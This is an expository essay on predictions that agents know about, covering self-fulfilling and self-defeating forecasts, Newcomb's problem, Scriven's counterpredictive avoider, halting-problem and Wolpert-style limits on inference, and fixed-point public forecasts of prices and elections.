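# Predicting an agent that knows its predictor

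## Agents, predictors and what each can know

People and organisations often know, or can find out, what others expect them to do. Economists, sociologists and philosophers have asked since at least the 1920s what happens to a prediction once the agent knows about it. The agent is the person, group or program that makes a choice. A predictor is anyone or anything that forms an expectation of that choice by any means, such as a theory, a statistical model or a hunch.

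In a story the philosopher Roger Buck told in 1963, an agricultural economist foresees an oversupply of wheat and forecasts a sharp fall in the price. The growers believe the forecast and turn much of their land over to other uses, so the glut never comes and the price may even rise a little. Harel (2026), in *Self-defeating and self-fulfilling reactivity*, treats this story as the classic illustration of the problem. The economist may have made no mistake about supply and demand, and the forecast might well have come true if the growers had never seen it.

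### What the agent may know

The growers knew the prediction itself. An agent can also learn a prediction without anyone stating it outright. *A More Fulfilling (and Frustrating) Take on Reflexive Predictions* (Kopec, 2011) gives the example of a teacher who puts a new pupil in the reading group for poor performers, which discloses a prediction to anyone who knows what the group is for.

An agent can also work out the prediction itself if it knows the method well enough to recompute the result. In 1965 the philosopher Michael Scriven built an argument on an agent with the same information and predictive powers as its predictor. Rummens and Cuypers argue in *Determinism and the Paradox of Predictability* (2009) that this has the same logical structure as telling the agent the prediction, since its choice depends on the prediction either way. The condition is demanding, because the agent needs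 the predictor's data as well as its formula and has to finish the calculation before it acts. It is much easier to meet when the method is a published theory. Harel points out that people who trust a theory can sometimes deduce its predictions themselves, so an economist with a well-known model of the wheat market may gain nothing by keeping one forecast secret.

Some agents know only the signals, meaning the observable traits or acts from which the predictor infers what it cannot observe. Neal (2026), in *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two*, imagines a predictor that measures people's height, weight and head size and looks up their age, birthplace and grades. Nobody can change their birthplace, but a student who finds out early enough that grades count can work to improve them, perhaps without knowing how the predictor weighs them or what it will conclude. Once students work on their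 grades to influence the prediction, the grades may stop indicating what they used to (the problem behind Goodhart's law).

Finally, an agent may know that someone is predicting it without knowing the forecast. It then can't deliberately confirm or contradict the forecast, but knowing that it is being predicted can still change its behaviour. Harel describes a related worry among social scientists about experiments and rankings, where people act differently because they know that someone is observing, evaluating or measuring them.

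### Reaction functions and fixed points

Suppose the agent learns the prediction p. Its reaction function g gives the outcome g(p) that then follows. If g(p) = p, the prediction comes true even though the agent knows it, and p is a fixed point of g. Take an agent that must choose 0 or 1:

- Contrary agent: g(0) = 1 and g(1) = 0, so there is no fixed point.
- Compliant agent: g(0) = 0 and g(1) = 1, so both predictions are fixed points.

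A predictor that has to announce its prediction to the contrary agent will be wrong whichever number it picks. If it announces its prediction to the compliant agent, which Rummens and Cuypers describe as having a "fatalist" mechanism, it will always be right, but a predictor that knew nothing about the agent would do equally well.

Most agents fall somewhere in between. Suppose wheat would sell at $4 a bushel if nobody published a forecast, and that a public forecast of p dollars leads to a price of g(p) = 9 − p/2, because growers plant less when they expect a lower price. If an economist publishes a forecast of $4, the price will be $7. If she publishes $7 instead, it will be $5.50. But a forecast of $6 leads to a price of $6, so it comes true even though growers react to it as they do to any other forecast. Fixed-point theorems give general conditions under which such a number exists. To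 find it, the predictor has to know g, which is much more than knowing what the price would be without a forecast.

### Reflexive predictions

According to *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (Perdomo, 2025), the economist Oskar Morgenstern argued in his 1928 thesis that accurate economic forecasts are generally impossible, because publishing a forecast can make it false. One of his illustrations was Sherlock Holmes and Moriarty, each trying to outguess the other over a train journey. Morgenstern's general conclusion is too strong, since the $6 forecast above is both public and correct.

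Merton (1948), in *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy*, described the opposite case and gave it the name still used today. A self-fulfilling prophecy, for Merton, begins as a false belief about a situation and prompts new behaviour that makes the belief true. In his parable, set in 1932, a rumour spreads that a flourishing bank is insolvent, and depositors withdraw so much money that the bank fails. Anyone who said the bank was insolvent can then cite its failure as proof that they were right all along.

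Merton's main concern was race in America. White trade unionists kept Black workers out of their unions, saying that they were strikebreakers. Shut out of union jobs, many of those workers had few ways to earn a living except strikebreaking. To test whether the exclusion or the strikebreaking came first, Merton looks at industries where the unions had since admitted Black workers, and writes that Black strikebreaking had virtually disappeared there. That fits his account well, although those unions may have differed from the rest in other ways. He discussed cases like the wheat one, which he called the "suicidal prophecy", only in a footnote. Other writers have since renamed or rediscovered the self-fulfilling kind several times. *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies* (2009), a chapter in an Oxford handbook of sociology, lists the philosopher Karl Popper's "Oedipus effect" among the later names.

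In 1950, Popper approached the question from physics, asking whether a predictor that is part of the physical world could predict its own future. Rummens and Cuypers summarise three arguments that it could not. Two are based on the difficulty a physical machine has in holding a complete description of itself, including its own describing. The third uses Kurt Gödel's incompleteness theorems in logic to argue that a computer cannot predict whether it will be able to settle a certain mathematical question about the consistency of its own information. Rummens and Cuypers reply to this third argument that one could build a predictor that returns an error message when it meets mathematical questions, and that the error message would be easy to predict. They find none of the arguments fully convincing, and report that Popper seems to have had doubts himself.

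Buck's 1963 paper, the source of the wheat story, gave the first careful definition of a reflexive prediction. It set four conditions, which Harel quotes. First, the prediction would have had a different truth-value if its author had kept it private instead of publishing it, or the other way round. Second, the people involved hold the beliefs they act on only because of that publication or silence. Third, they believe the prediction and act on it, or would have done so had they heard it. Fourth, something about the publication or its effects is abnormal, or at least surprises the predictor or whoever calls the prediction reflexive. Grünbaum (1963), in *Comments on Professor Roger Buck's Paper "Reflexive Predictions"*, endorsed this reliance on a tacit contrast between normal and disturbed conditions. Without some such contrast, it is hard to say whether publication or silence counts as the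 interference.

Kopec thinks it is too strict to require that a reflexive prediction change its own truth-value. Suppose Smith leads Jones by nine votes among decided voters, and ten more voters will each toss a coin. Without a prediction, Jones wins only if all ten coins favour him (a 1 in 1,024 chance). Now an analyst predicts on television that Jones will win, which leads 18 people who had not meant to vote to turn out for him. Smith now wins only if all ten coins favour him. The broadcast has taken Jones from almost certain defeat to almost certain victory, but it did not guarantee a different result, so a strict test of truth-value would exclude the case. Kopec therefore calls a prediction "weakly reflexive" if spreading it changes the probability of the predicted event. It is self-fulfilling if the probability goes up and self-frustrating (more commonly, self-defeating) if it goes down.

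So Buck's definition depends on truth and Kopec's on chance. Kopec also drops the requirement that anyone be surprised and, following a 1973 paper by George Romanos, the requirement that anyone believe the prediction. Harel objects to dropping the belief requirement. Suppose a scholar predicts how many papers will appear in open journals of scientometrics, the study of scientific output, and the figure is one too high. The scholar then publishes the prediction as a paper in one of those journals, which raises the count by one and makes the prediction true, though no one has reacted to it. This prediction is reflexive on Kopec's definition but not on Buck's. Harel's objection seems fair if we are interested in what agents do with their knowledge, but it gives no reason to return to truth-values, and Harel allows that a version of his own definition could use probabilities.

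Belief also matters to whether machines count. In 1956, Adolf Grünbaum described a homing missile that corrects its course and hits its target after a computer predicts a miss and sends it this information as new instructions. He asked how this differs from the case of the wheat growers. Buck answered that the missile obeys orders and has no beliefs to act on. Harel concludes, plausibly, that each man's definition had already settled the question.

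Reflexive predictions also make it harder to test the theory behind them. If publication makes the event certain, the event will happen whether the theory is true or false, so seeing it happen is no evidence either way. Weaker effects can reduce or even reverse the evidence. Kopec imagines three voters, A, B and C, who each toss a fair coin between candidates X and Y, and an analyst who predicts a win for X on the hypothesis that A will vote for X. With no announcement, X wins with probability 3/4 if the hypothesis is true and 1/4 if it is false, so a win for X favours the hypothesis by three to one. If the announcement makes B vote for X outright, the ratio drops to two to one. If it instead makes A vote first and openly, and B and C then rally to X only if A has voted for Y, X wins with probability 3/4 if the hypothesis is true and with certainty if it is false, so a win for X is evidence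 against the hypothesis. Kopec admits these cases are highly unrealistic, but an analyst who did not know which one applied could mistake evidence against the hypothesis for evidence in its favour.

### Accuracy, calibration and who loses

A predictor can be calibrated without being accurate. Accuracy is how often, or how closely, predictions match what happens. Calibration is how well stated probabilities match frequencies. For example, if a forecaster is calibrated, it rains on 70% of the days given a 70% chance of rain. In a town where it rains seven days in ten, a forecaster who says "70%" every morning without looking out of the window is perfectly calibrated, but the forecast doesn't help anyone decide which days to carry an umbrella. Perdomo proves that forecasts that influence the outcome can likewise match the resulting probabilities exactly and still explain none of the variation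 in what happens. If an agent reacts to its predictor by tossing a coin, no one can predict its actions accurately, but a forecast of 50% for heads stays calibrated.

Whether the agent gains by knowing the prediction is a separate question. The wheat growers upset the forecast, and those who switched did so to avoid selling into a glut, but if the price did rise, the growers who ignored the economist may have done best. The depositors in Merton's parable made the rumour come true and destroyed their own bank. Merton also mentions a student who becomes easier to predict and worse off, because the student is convinced of failing an examination, worries instead of studying, and fails.

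### Newcomb's problem

The best-known puzzle about an agent and its predictor is Newcomb's problem. *Newcomb's Problem and Two Principles of Choice* (Nozick, 1969) was the first published discussion of it. There are two boxes, a transparent one that holds $1,000 and an opaque one that holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. The agent may take both boxes or only the opaque one. Beforehand, a predictor put the million in the opaque box if it predicted that the agent would take only that box, and left it empty if it predicted that the agent would take both. Nozick asks the reader to imagine a predictor that has never been known to get such a prediction wrong.

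| | Predictor expected one box | Predictor expected both boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Agent takes one box | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Agent takes both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

Evidential decision theory (EDT) holds that an agent should judge an act by the outcomes to expect given that the agent does it. If the agent takes one box, the predictor very probably foresaw this and put the million in it, whereas if the agent takes both, the predictor very probably left that box empty. If the predictor is right 90% of the time whichever choice the agent makes, taking one box is worth $900,000 on average and taking both is worth $101,000. With these sums, EDT favours taking one box if the predictor's accuracy is above 50.05%.

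Causal decision theory (CDT) is the view that an agent should judge an act by what it causes. By the time the agent chooses, the million is either in the opaque box or not, and the choice can't change that. Whatever the chance that the million is there, taking both boxes yields $1,000 more. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* distinguishes auspicious acts from efficacious ones. Taking only the opaque box is auspicious because it is evidence that the million is there, but it is not efficacious because it doesn't cause the million to be there.

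EDT and CDT lead to different choices only if the agent's knowledge meets certain conditions, which Neal sets out. The agent knows the rules and the predictor's accuracy, and may know something of the predictor's method, but does not know the prediction. It also has ample time to think after the predictor has filled the boxes, and knows nothing else (such as having a headache or a half-formed leaning towards one box) that ought to change its estimate of how likely the predictor is to be right, given either choice. An agent that could recompute the prediction would break these conditions, because it would know what was in the opaque box. It would then be choosing between $1,000,000 and $1,001,000, or between nothing and $1,000, and under both EDT and CDT it should take both boxes.

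## Agents that do the opposite of what is predicted

The agent in Scriven's 1965 argument wants above all to prove its predictor wrong, unlike the agent in Newcomb's problem, which wants money and has nothing against its predictor. Scriven's agent might lose something if the predictor knew its choice in advance, or it might just dislike being predicted. *Scriven on Human Unpredictability* (Lewis and Richardson, 1966) calls this agent the avoider.

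Suppose the avoider will turn left or right at a junction. Scriven's argument then runs:

1. If the predictor announces "left", the avoider turns right, and if it announces "right", the avoider turns left.
2. If the predictor keeps its prediction secret, an avoider with the same information and enough time recomputes it and turns the other way.
3. So the prediction will be false whatever it is, however much the predictor knows and however well it calculates.

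The predictor cannot succeed by reversing its result. Suppose its calculation gives "left". It knows that the avoider will then turn right, so it predicts "right" instead. But the reversal is now part of the calculation, and an avoider that repeats the whole calculation will also arrive at "right" and turn left. Lewis and Richardson describe reversal as a frequent first response to Scriven, and point out that it makes no difference how many times the predictor reverses itself. If it ever settles on a final prediction, the avoider will arrive at the same one and do the opposite.

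Scriven concluded that human behaviour has an essential unpredictability, which does not depend on randomness in physics or on gaps in the predictor's knowledge. (An avoider could also let a quantum device choose for it, but that would only make it as unpredictable as the device.) The avoider doesn't have to be human. Ismael (2019), in *Determinism, Counterpredictive Devices, and the Impossibility of Laplacean Intelligences*, describes a box that receives a prediction of whether it will flash a red or a green light and flashes the other one. An agent or device that does this, such as the contrary agent with its choice of 0 or 1, is counterpredictive. Even a very short computer program can be counterpredictive. But the box can only do what step 1 describes, because someone has to give it the prediction, whereas Scriven's avoider can work the prediction out unaided.

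### Who finishes the calculation

Lewis and Richardson found a hidden premise in step 2. The predictor's failure is interesting only if the predictor is as good as any could be. If it ran out of time, its failure shows only that it was too slow. So the predictor must be able to do enough calculation to finish, and the avoider must be able to do enough to copy it. But the more the avoider calculates, the more the predictor must calculate to foresee the result, which in turn gives the avoider more to copy. Scriven assumes that there are amounts of calculation that would let both finish. Lewis and Richardson call this assumption the Compatibility Premise and see no reason to accept it.

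Some invented numbers show what can go wrong. Let p be the number of steps the predictor has time for, and a the number the avoider has time for. Suppose the predictor works by simulating the avoider step by step, which takes as many steps as the avoider has plus some overhead c. The avoider copies the predictor step by step and then needs d more steps to reverse the answer. So

- the predictor finishes if p ≥ a + c;
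- the avoider finishes if a ≥ p + d.

If both finished, p would have to be at least p + c + d, which is impossible when c and d are positive. With c = 100 and d = 50, there are three possible cases:

| Steps available | Predictor needs | Avoider needs | Who finishes | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| p = 1,100, a = 1,000 | 1,100 | 1,150 | Predictor | The prediction comes true |
| p = 1,000, a = 1,100 | 1,200 | 1,050 | Avoider | The predictor has to guess, and the avoider can copy and defy the guess |
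| p = 1,000, a = 1,000 | 1,100 | 1,050 | Neither | One guess against another |

The Compatibility Premise would hold if the predictor and the avoider both had good enough shortcuts. If each needed only 100 steps more than half the other's total, 200 steps each would be enough. But then the predictor would finish with the right answer, and the avoider would copy that answer and make it wrong. Since that can't happen, Lewis and Richardson treat Scriven's argument as a disproof of the premise. This seems right, and it means that a predictor and an avoider of this kind can't both have such shortcuts.

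Lewis and Richardson also explain why the premise is easy to miss. The claim that both sides can in principle do enough calculation to finish sounds harmless because it is ambiguous. Any given avoider could meet a predictor with enough steps, and any given predictor could meet an avoider with enough steps, but they cannot both have enough when they face each other. The conclusion is ambiguous in the same way. In the example, a predictor with 1,000 steps loses to an avoider with 1,050, and a predictor with a million steps loses to an avoider with 1,000,050. Lewis and Richardson accept that each predictor can be beaten by some avoider. But no avoider beats every predictor, because a predictor with enough additional steps can always predict it. For the avoider with 1,050 steps, 1,150 are enough. Scriven needed an avoider that beats every predictor, because only then would there be a choice that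 nobody could predict even in principle.

Scriven could suppose instead that the avoider has no limit, and puts off its choice until it has either copied the prediction or found out that the predictor can't finish. No finite number of steps would be enough to predict such an avoider. Lewis and Richardson reply that if the avoider can be unlimited, so can the predictor. If either one finished, the other would have a fixed amount of work left and would eventually finish too, which would make the Compatibility Premise true. So if the premise is false, neither ever finishes. The avoider would therefore need to be capable of endless calculation, not just any finite amount, and Lewis and Richardson do not grant that endless calculation is possible even in principle. It is also hard to reconcile with Scriven's own description, in which the avoider has a deadline.

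None of this helps a predictor that has to show its prediction to Ismael's box. The box needs hardly any calculation, so the predictor will be wrong however much time and computing power it has. Ismael says the causal order is what matters here, because the prediction comes before the flash and helps to cause it. Rummens and Cuypers likewise remove the race by requiring the predictor to write down its prediction at a set time, early enough for the agent to read it and respond. So Lewis and Richardson refute the claim that a secret prediction must fail, but their argument does not apply to an announced one.

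### Programs that predict programs

The paradox has a close parallel in computer science. In 1936 Alan Turing proved that no program can solve the halting problem, which is to determine, for every program and every input, whether the program will eventually halt or run for ever. Dorst's *Laws, Melodies, and the Paradox of Predictability* compares this proof with the paradox. If a general halting tester existed, one could write a second program that runs the tester on its own code. This program loops for ever if the tester predicts that it will halt, and halts if the tester predicts that it will run for ever. The tester is wrong either way, so it cannot exist.

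Nayakar and Srikanth (2012), in *Uncomputability and free will*, write out a version for agents that choose between 0 and 1. Suppose a program A can predict any agent. Given the agent's code S and an input i, it returns A(S; i), which always equals the agent's actual choice S(i). Now build an agent R that takes a piece of code p as its input, runs A to find out what p would do if p received its own code, and outputs the opposite:

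R(p) = 1 − A(p; p).

When R runs on its own code, R(R) = 1 − A(R; R) by construction. If A predicted this output correctly, A(R; R) would equal R(R), so R(R) would have to be both 0 and 1. A must therefore either give a wrong answer about this output or never answer.

If A works by simulation, it never produces an answer. To predict R, it has to simulate R, which begins by running A on R, which has to simulate R, and so on. As in the endless calculation that Lewis and Richardson described, this happens because each program has to run all of the other's steps and a few more.

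Nayakar and Srikanth also try to derive the result directly from the halting problem, using a program that outputs 0 if some other program halts and 1 if it doesn't. That step fails because such a program would itself solve the halting problem. It can easily be repaired by having the program run the other one and output 0 if that one halts. A predictor that could always tell whether this program would ever output 0 would solve the halting problem, so no such predictor exists.

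The proof supports Scriven less than it may seem to. R contains a copy of A, so it is built to defeat only that predictor. If A returns a wrong answer about R, another predictor, B, can run A, reverse its answer and get R right. Someone can then build a new avoider around B. So although some avoider can beat any given predictor, again no single avoider beats them all. The proof also doesn't support Nayakar and Srikanth's larger claim that free will requires something uncomputable and outside physics. If A always gave an answer, R would be an ordinary program that any computer could run.

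According to Takács (2025) in *One Approach to the Necessary Conditions of Free Will*, Victor Gijsbers holds that the paradox of predictability has the same structure as Turing's proof. On this view, the paradox requires neither an announcement nor a predictor inside the universe. The agent only needs to be able to carry out the calculation that produces the prediction. Takács writes that Rummens has dismissed this as an artificial mathematical construction with no bearing on human agents.

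The parallel is exact for Scriven's avoider, which recomputes the prediction, but seems looser for the box with two lights. Two lines fully describe the box's behavior, and nothing about it is undecidable. A bystander who sees which prediction goes in can say with certainty which light will flash.

### Devices that try to infer each other

*Physical limits of inference* (Wolpert, 2007) shows that even a computer more powerful than anything Turing described would not escape this problem. The paper starts from the set of all histories of the universe that agree with the laws of physics. An inference device is anything with a setup and a conclusion. The setup covers the data, the program and the user's question, and the conclusion is a yes or a no. Both are facts about the history in which the device exists.

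The device infers a fact about the world if, for each value the fact could have, the user can choose a setup that guarantees a correct answer when the device is asked whether the fact has that value. To infer tomorrow's weather, for example, a device needs one setup that guarantees the right answer to "will it rain?" and another that guarantees the right answer to "will it stay dry?". Wolpert's definition covers observation and memory as well as prediction and assumes nothing about how the device works.

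For every device there is at least one yes-or-no fact that it can't infer, such as the opposite of its own conclusion. If the question is "will your answer be no?", both yes and no are wrong. Wolpert also gives a version that looks more like physics. Deterministic laws carry each state of the universe in which a computer's display reads "yes" at noon forward to a state at one o'clock, and H is the set of those later states. At noon, the computer has to answer whether the universe will be outside H at one o'clock. If it displays "yes", the universe will be in H, and if it displays "no", the universe will be outside H. It is wrong in both cases, even if its program already contains the correct answer.

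Extra computing power does not remove these limits. In *Constraints on physical reality arising from a formalization of knowledge*, Wolpert (2017) adds that they would hold in a finite universe without quantum mechanics or chaos, and even for agents that could send signals faster than light. He calls some of the proofs almost trivial and says the interest is in what they imply.

The limits on pairs of devices are closer to the case of a predictor and its agent. One device infers another if it infers the other's conclusion. Suppose Ann's device and Ben's device could each infer the other. Ann would then have a setup that guarantees that her conclusion is the same as Ben's, and Ben would have one that guarantees that his is the opposite of Ann's (the setup for asking whether her device will say no). If both of them can choose these setups in the same history, their conclusions would have to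 be both the same and opposite, which is impossible. So under Wolpert's definitions, two devices can't each infer the other if their users can choose any setups independently. Holmes and Moriarty are in this position if one wants to meet the other, who wants to avoid him, and each claims to be infallible about his opponent. Wolpert also proves that no universe can contain more than one "strong" inference device, his counterpart to a universal Turing machine (a computer that can run any other computer's program). His 2017 paper extends the theory to fallible devices and includes a result about the product of two devices' error probabilities that formally resembles Heisenberg's uncertainty principle.

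Wolpert concludes that, in a limited sense, the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace was wrong to claim that someone who knew enough about the present could predict the future without error. But he proves that for any fact that could have turned out in more than one way, there is a possible device that infers it. As with Scriven's avoider, every device fails on some question that another possible device could answer. Wolpert adds that these limits often don't matter in practice, since people usually want answers to particular questions, not all of them.

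### Determinism without a perfect predictor

A universe is deterministic if its laws and its complete state at one time fix everything that happens later. Laplace wrote in 1814 that nothing would be uncertain for an intellect that knew all the forces and positions in nature and could analyse them. Philosophers ask what would happen if such an intellect had to reveal its prediction to a counterpredictive device, which does the opposite of whatever is predicted. The intellect's prediction should be correct, but the device would make it wrong, so one of the assumptions must be false.

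Takács argues that "scientific determinism" contradicts itself. She imagines a superintelligent computer, SIP9000, that has every physical law and all the computing power it needs. At 11:59 it must predict whether a red or a blue bulb will light at noon by pressing the button of that color. A circuit called the Negator detects which button it presses and lights the bulb of the other color. If there is a correct prediction for every event, SIP9000 should be able to give one here, but it can't.

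Her argument is valid for scientific determinism as she defines it, which requires that a predictor that is itself part of the physical world could calculate every event exactly. Her contradiction rules out such a predictor, but it does not show that the laws leave any event undetermined. In her own example they leave none undetermined, because the choice of button settles which bulb will light.

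Rummens and Cuypers keep determinism and distinguish embedded from external predictors. An embedded predictor is part of the universe it makes predictions about, so its prediction is a physical event, such as a number on a slip of paper. An external predictor is an imaginary observer whose predictions have no effects in that universe. Suppose the embedded predictor writes down a number, P, and the agent then chooses a number, A. The initial state and the laws fix both. The external predictor only has to set its own prediction, P*, equal to A. The embedded predictor needs P to equal A, but nothing guarantees that they will match, and they never do if the agent reads P and is counterpredictive.

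Suppose the embedded predictor writes 0 whenever it can't find a consistent answer. The agent reads the 0 and chooses 1. An external observer can foresee this, and so can the embedded predictor. But even if the embedded predictor knows that the agent will choose 1, it can't write 1, because the agent would then choose 0.

According to Takács, Gijsbers objects that being outside the universe doesn't help a predictor. If the agent can run the algorithm the external predictor uses, it can do the opposite of what the algorithm predicts. This is correct only if the agent has enough steps to finish running the algorithm. In the earlier example, an external observer with 1,150 steps could predict an avoider that has 1,050, and the avoider would have no way to read the result. Gijsbers shows that an external predictor needs some computational advantage over the agent, as well as a place to keep its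 prediction where the agent can't read it.

Takács thinks Rummens and Cuypers overlooked a more basic case, in which the predictor and the agent are the same person. Following the neuroscientist Donald MacKay, she imagines a man whose brain works as mechanically as a clock. A computer uses complete data about his brain to calculate what he will decide, then shows him the result. Reading it changes his brain, so the calculation no longer describes the brain that will make the decision. He needs a new prediction, which will change his brain again when he reads it, and so on. Takács infers that no physical agent can predict itself.

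This goes too far, because a changed brain can still make the same decision. If the screen shows that Peter will order coffee, and he wanted coffee anyway, he will probably order it. That prediction is a fixed point of his reaction function, and a computer that allowed for the effect of the screen could look for one. The function has no fixed point only if Peter is determined to defy the screen. In a simpler case from Ismael, someone asks a computer what answer it is about to display, and anything it displays will be correct. She thinks that making a decision is similar, because whatever people decide, it is true that they decided it. She also rejects the physicist Seth Lloyd's suggestion that people feel free because no one can work out their own decision faster than by making it. She argues that a faster method would not help, since people could take its result into account and then decide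 otherwise.

Ismael's main argument is that determinism never implied that a perfect embedded predictor was possible. In Newton's physics, a list of past events fixes what happens next only if the list is complete, because a body missing from it could exert a force that changes the outcome. An embedded predictor could keep adding to its list but never establish that it was complete. The argument is cleaner in relativity, where nothing travels faster than light. If SIP9000 presses its button at 11:59, it can't know about anything whose light hasn't reached it yet, but influences from up to a light-minute (about 18 million kilometres) farther away in every direction could reach the bulbs by noon.

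This explains why an embedded predictor can't have complete information. But it doesn't explain why SIP9000 is wrong every time, since distant influences would hardly ever affect a pair of bulbs on a table. To explain that, Ismael adds that the prediction is itself one of the causes of what it predicts. Once the prediction has gone in, someone else can easily predict what the box will do, but SIP9000 can't, because it would have to know its own prediction before making it and then revise it in light of that knowledge.

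Dorst argues that missing information can't fully explain why the prediction fails. A predictor that can't know its list is complete could still guess that it is, and be right. If it also has the right laws and calculates correctly, its prediction ought to be true, yet the device will still falsify it. Dorst adds that some possible universes, such as a grid of cells with clearly marked edges, are simple enough for an inhabitant to learn the whole state.

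Dorst imagines a researcher, Avi, who makes an educated guess about the laws of nature and the state of the universe at some past time. Her colleague Trey plans to build a counterpredictive device, use her guess to calculate what the device will do, and feed it that prediction. If Trey calculates correctly and the device works, Avi's guess must be false, and so must any revision of it. This is odd because her guess is about a past state and laws that, on most views, already hold.

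Dorst's solution is a Humean view of laws, on which the laws of nature only summarise everything that ever happens. Avi's guess and Trey's device are then part of what the laws summarise, so making a guess can change what the laws are. But if facts about the future already exist, the summary is already settled. Dorst accepts that the solution therefore also requires a view of time on which the future is not yet real, which is hard to reconcile with relativity.

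A simpler explanation may be that, in a deterministic universe, the past state Avi is guessing about also determines what she will guess and what Trey will do with her guess. Her guess isn't independent of that state, so future events don't have to affect the past to make it wrong. No past state leads to a correct guess, a correct calculation and a working device, much as no number equals itself plus one. Dorst would probably say that this repeats the logical impossibility instead of explaining it. But Dorst also allows that there may be nothing more to explain, and one puzzle seems a weak reason to adopt a new theory of laws and time.

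### Sealed predictions

A counterpredictive agent can defy a prediction only if it learns the prediction before acting. Aaronson (2013), in *The Ghost in the Quantum Turing Machine*, argues that the paradox therefore can't stop one person, Alice, from predicting another, Bob. She can seal her prediction in an envelope and let him open it after he has chosen. Or she can send him a cryptographic commitment, a coded message that he can't read until she gives him the key and that she can't alter in the meantime. Aaronson thinks that if she did this reliably, it would probably change Bob's idea of himself as much as hearing the predictions in advance would.

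Alice also needs more computing power than Bob, since hiding her answer in an envelope doesn't stop him from recomputing it. She needs only slightly more. Aaronson cites a result from complexity theory that a program with about n^2.0001 steps, where n is the length of the input, can simulate any program that takes n² steps. For an input of a million symbols, that is only about 0.14% more steps, ignoring constant factors. He thinks the serious obstacle is physical, because Alice may be unable to collect enough information about Bob's brain without disturbing it.

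In one experiment that Aaronson reports, researchers used brain scans to predict which of two buttons a person would press, at least four seconds ahead. They were right about 60% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The experiment shows that a prediction can beat chance when the person has no opportunity to read it, but these predictions were much less accurate than an envelope whose prediction is always right.

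## Public forecasts that allow for the reaction they cause

A farmer can't use a sealed prediction to decide what to plant, so forecasters who want people to use their forecasts have to publish them. Morgenstern thought that this led to an endless regress. If a forecaster corrects a forecast to allow for people's reaction, people will react to the corrected forecast instead, making it wrong too, and the same will happen after every further correction.

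In *The Predictability of Social Events*, the economists Grunberg and Modigliani (1954) used a model of a commodity market to show that a public forecast can often be correct if it allows for the reaction it causes. In the same year Herbert Simon, who had learned of the problem from the economist Friedrich Hayek, reached the same conclusion about elections.

### Forecasts that stay true when published

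Suppose a newspaper forecasts the share of the vote that a candidate called Brown will get. The forecast p and the result g(p) both lie between 0 and 1. Suppose also that the reaction function g is continuous, so a tiny change in the forecast never makes the result jump. Then at least one forecast will come true:

1. If the newspaper forecasts 0, the result can't be lower than the forecast, so g(p) − p is zero or positive.
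2. If it forecasts 1, the result can't be higher than the forecast, so g(p) − p is zero or negative.
3. As the forecast rises from 0 to 1, g(p) − p changes without jumps, so it must be exactly zero somewhere. At that point g(p) = p.

Both 1954 papers used Brouwer's fixed-point theorem, which extends this result to forecasts of several numbers at once, such as the vote shares of five parties.

Simon was interested in two kinds of reaction. In a bandwagon effect, voters move towards the candidate they expect to win. In an underdog effect, they move towards the one they expect to lose. Here are two invented electorates:

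- Bandwagon: g(p) = 0.3 + 0.5p
- Underdog: g(p) = 0.75 − 0.5p

| Published forecast for Brown | Result with bandwagon voters | Result with underdog voters |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 50% | 55% |
| 50% | 55% | 50% |
| 60% | 60% | 45% |
| 70% | 65% | 40% |

The newspaper finds the forecast that comes true by solving g(p) = p. For the bandwagon voters, p = 0.3 + 0.5p gives p = 0.6. For the underdog voters, p = 0.75 − 0.5p gives p = 0.5.

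A forecast can be correct and still change the election. Suppose Brown would get 55% in either electorate if nobody published a forecast. With underdog voters, the only forecast that comes true is 50%, so a perfectly accurate newspaper turns her comfortable win into a tie. (If it ignored the reaction and published 55%, she would get 47.5% and lose.)

The newspaper could also look for the right number by repeatedly correcting its forecast. Starting from 55% with the underdog voters, it would get 47.5%, then 51.25%, then 49.4%, approaching 50%. Buck took the theorem to be about such a series of corrections, and thought that a correct public forecast was possible provided that the series converged. Grunberg and Modigliani (1965), in *Reflexive Prediction*, replied that he had misunderstood them, because the theorem doesn't need the series to converge. If the underdog voters reacted more strongly,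 with g(p) = 1.1 − 1.2p for forecasts near the middle of the range, the corrections would go from 55% to 44%, 57.2% and 41.4%, moving further from 50% each time. A forecast of 50% would still come true. Repeated correction is sure to work only when reactions are mild enough. Treutlein and Hudson, in *Stop-gradients lead to fixed point predictions*, give the condition that any change in the forecast must change the outcome by at most a fixed fraction, less than 1, of that change.

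### What the forecaster has to know

Like the economist forecasting the price of wheat, the newspaper has to know g, and an ordinary poll only measures how people intend to vote now. Palacio-Vera (2023), in *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions*, points out that the newspaper also has to know how far people will believe its forecast. Suppose half of the bandwagon voters ignore the forecast, and 55% of that half vote for Brown, as they would have anyway. Brown's share is then 0.425 + 0.25p, and the forecast that comes true is about 56.7%. A newspaper that expected everyone to believe its forecast would publish 60%, and Brown would get 57.5%.

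Palacio-Vera concludes that forecasters may never find the correct forecast even if it exists. Experience may not help much, because voters can change how they react once they get used to forecasts. The Lucas critique in economics concerns a similar problem with policies.

He also argues that forecasters can sometimes do without this knowledge. In his model, "hermits" do the opposite of what they expect most others to do, like drivers who choose between two routes and avoid the one they expect to be busy. After each journey, they correct their expectations by some fraction of the error. Suppose the balance point is 50% on each route, but drivers distrust a forecast of 50% and expect 70% on route A. Only 30% take it. If they correct four-fifths of their error each time, they expect 38% on the second journey and 62% take it. On the third, they expect 57% and 43% take it. The swings die out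 and the forecast eventually comes true. If they corrected the whole error each time, they would swing between 30% and 70% for ever.

This success is weaker than the one Grunberg and Modigliani had in mind. The forecast was badly wrong on the first day, and an election is held only once, so voters' reactions to a forecast can't stabilize over repeated rounds.

### Whole voters and sudden reactions

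The mathematician Karl Egil Aubert objected to Simon's use of continuous variables, because votes come in whole numbers. For example, suppose 101 people vote, and the underdog formula, rounded to the nearest vote, gives the number who choose Brown. If the newspaper forecasts 50 votes for her, she gets 51 and wins, but if it forecasts 51, she gets 50 and loses. Every other forecast is wrong by at least two votes, so no forecast of her vote comes true.

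Aubert is right about exact forecasts, but in this example the best forecasts miss by only one vote. Nobody would mind that error in an electorate of millions. The newspaper could also forecast Brown's chance of winning, which can change smoothly, unlike a whole number of votes.

He also doubted that mathematics alone could establish what is possible in society, and thought the proof unnecessary because published election forecasts had already come true. Only evidence can indeed show whether real reactions are continuous. But the theorem shows that every electorate that reacts continuously has a forecast that would succeed, which a few successful forecasts don't show.

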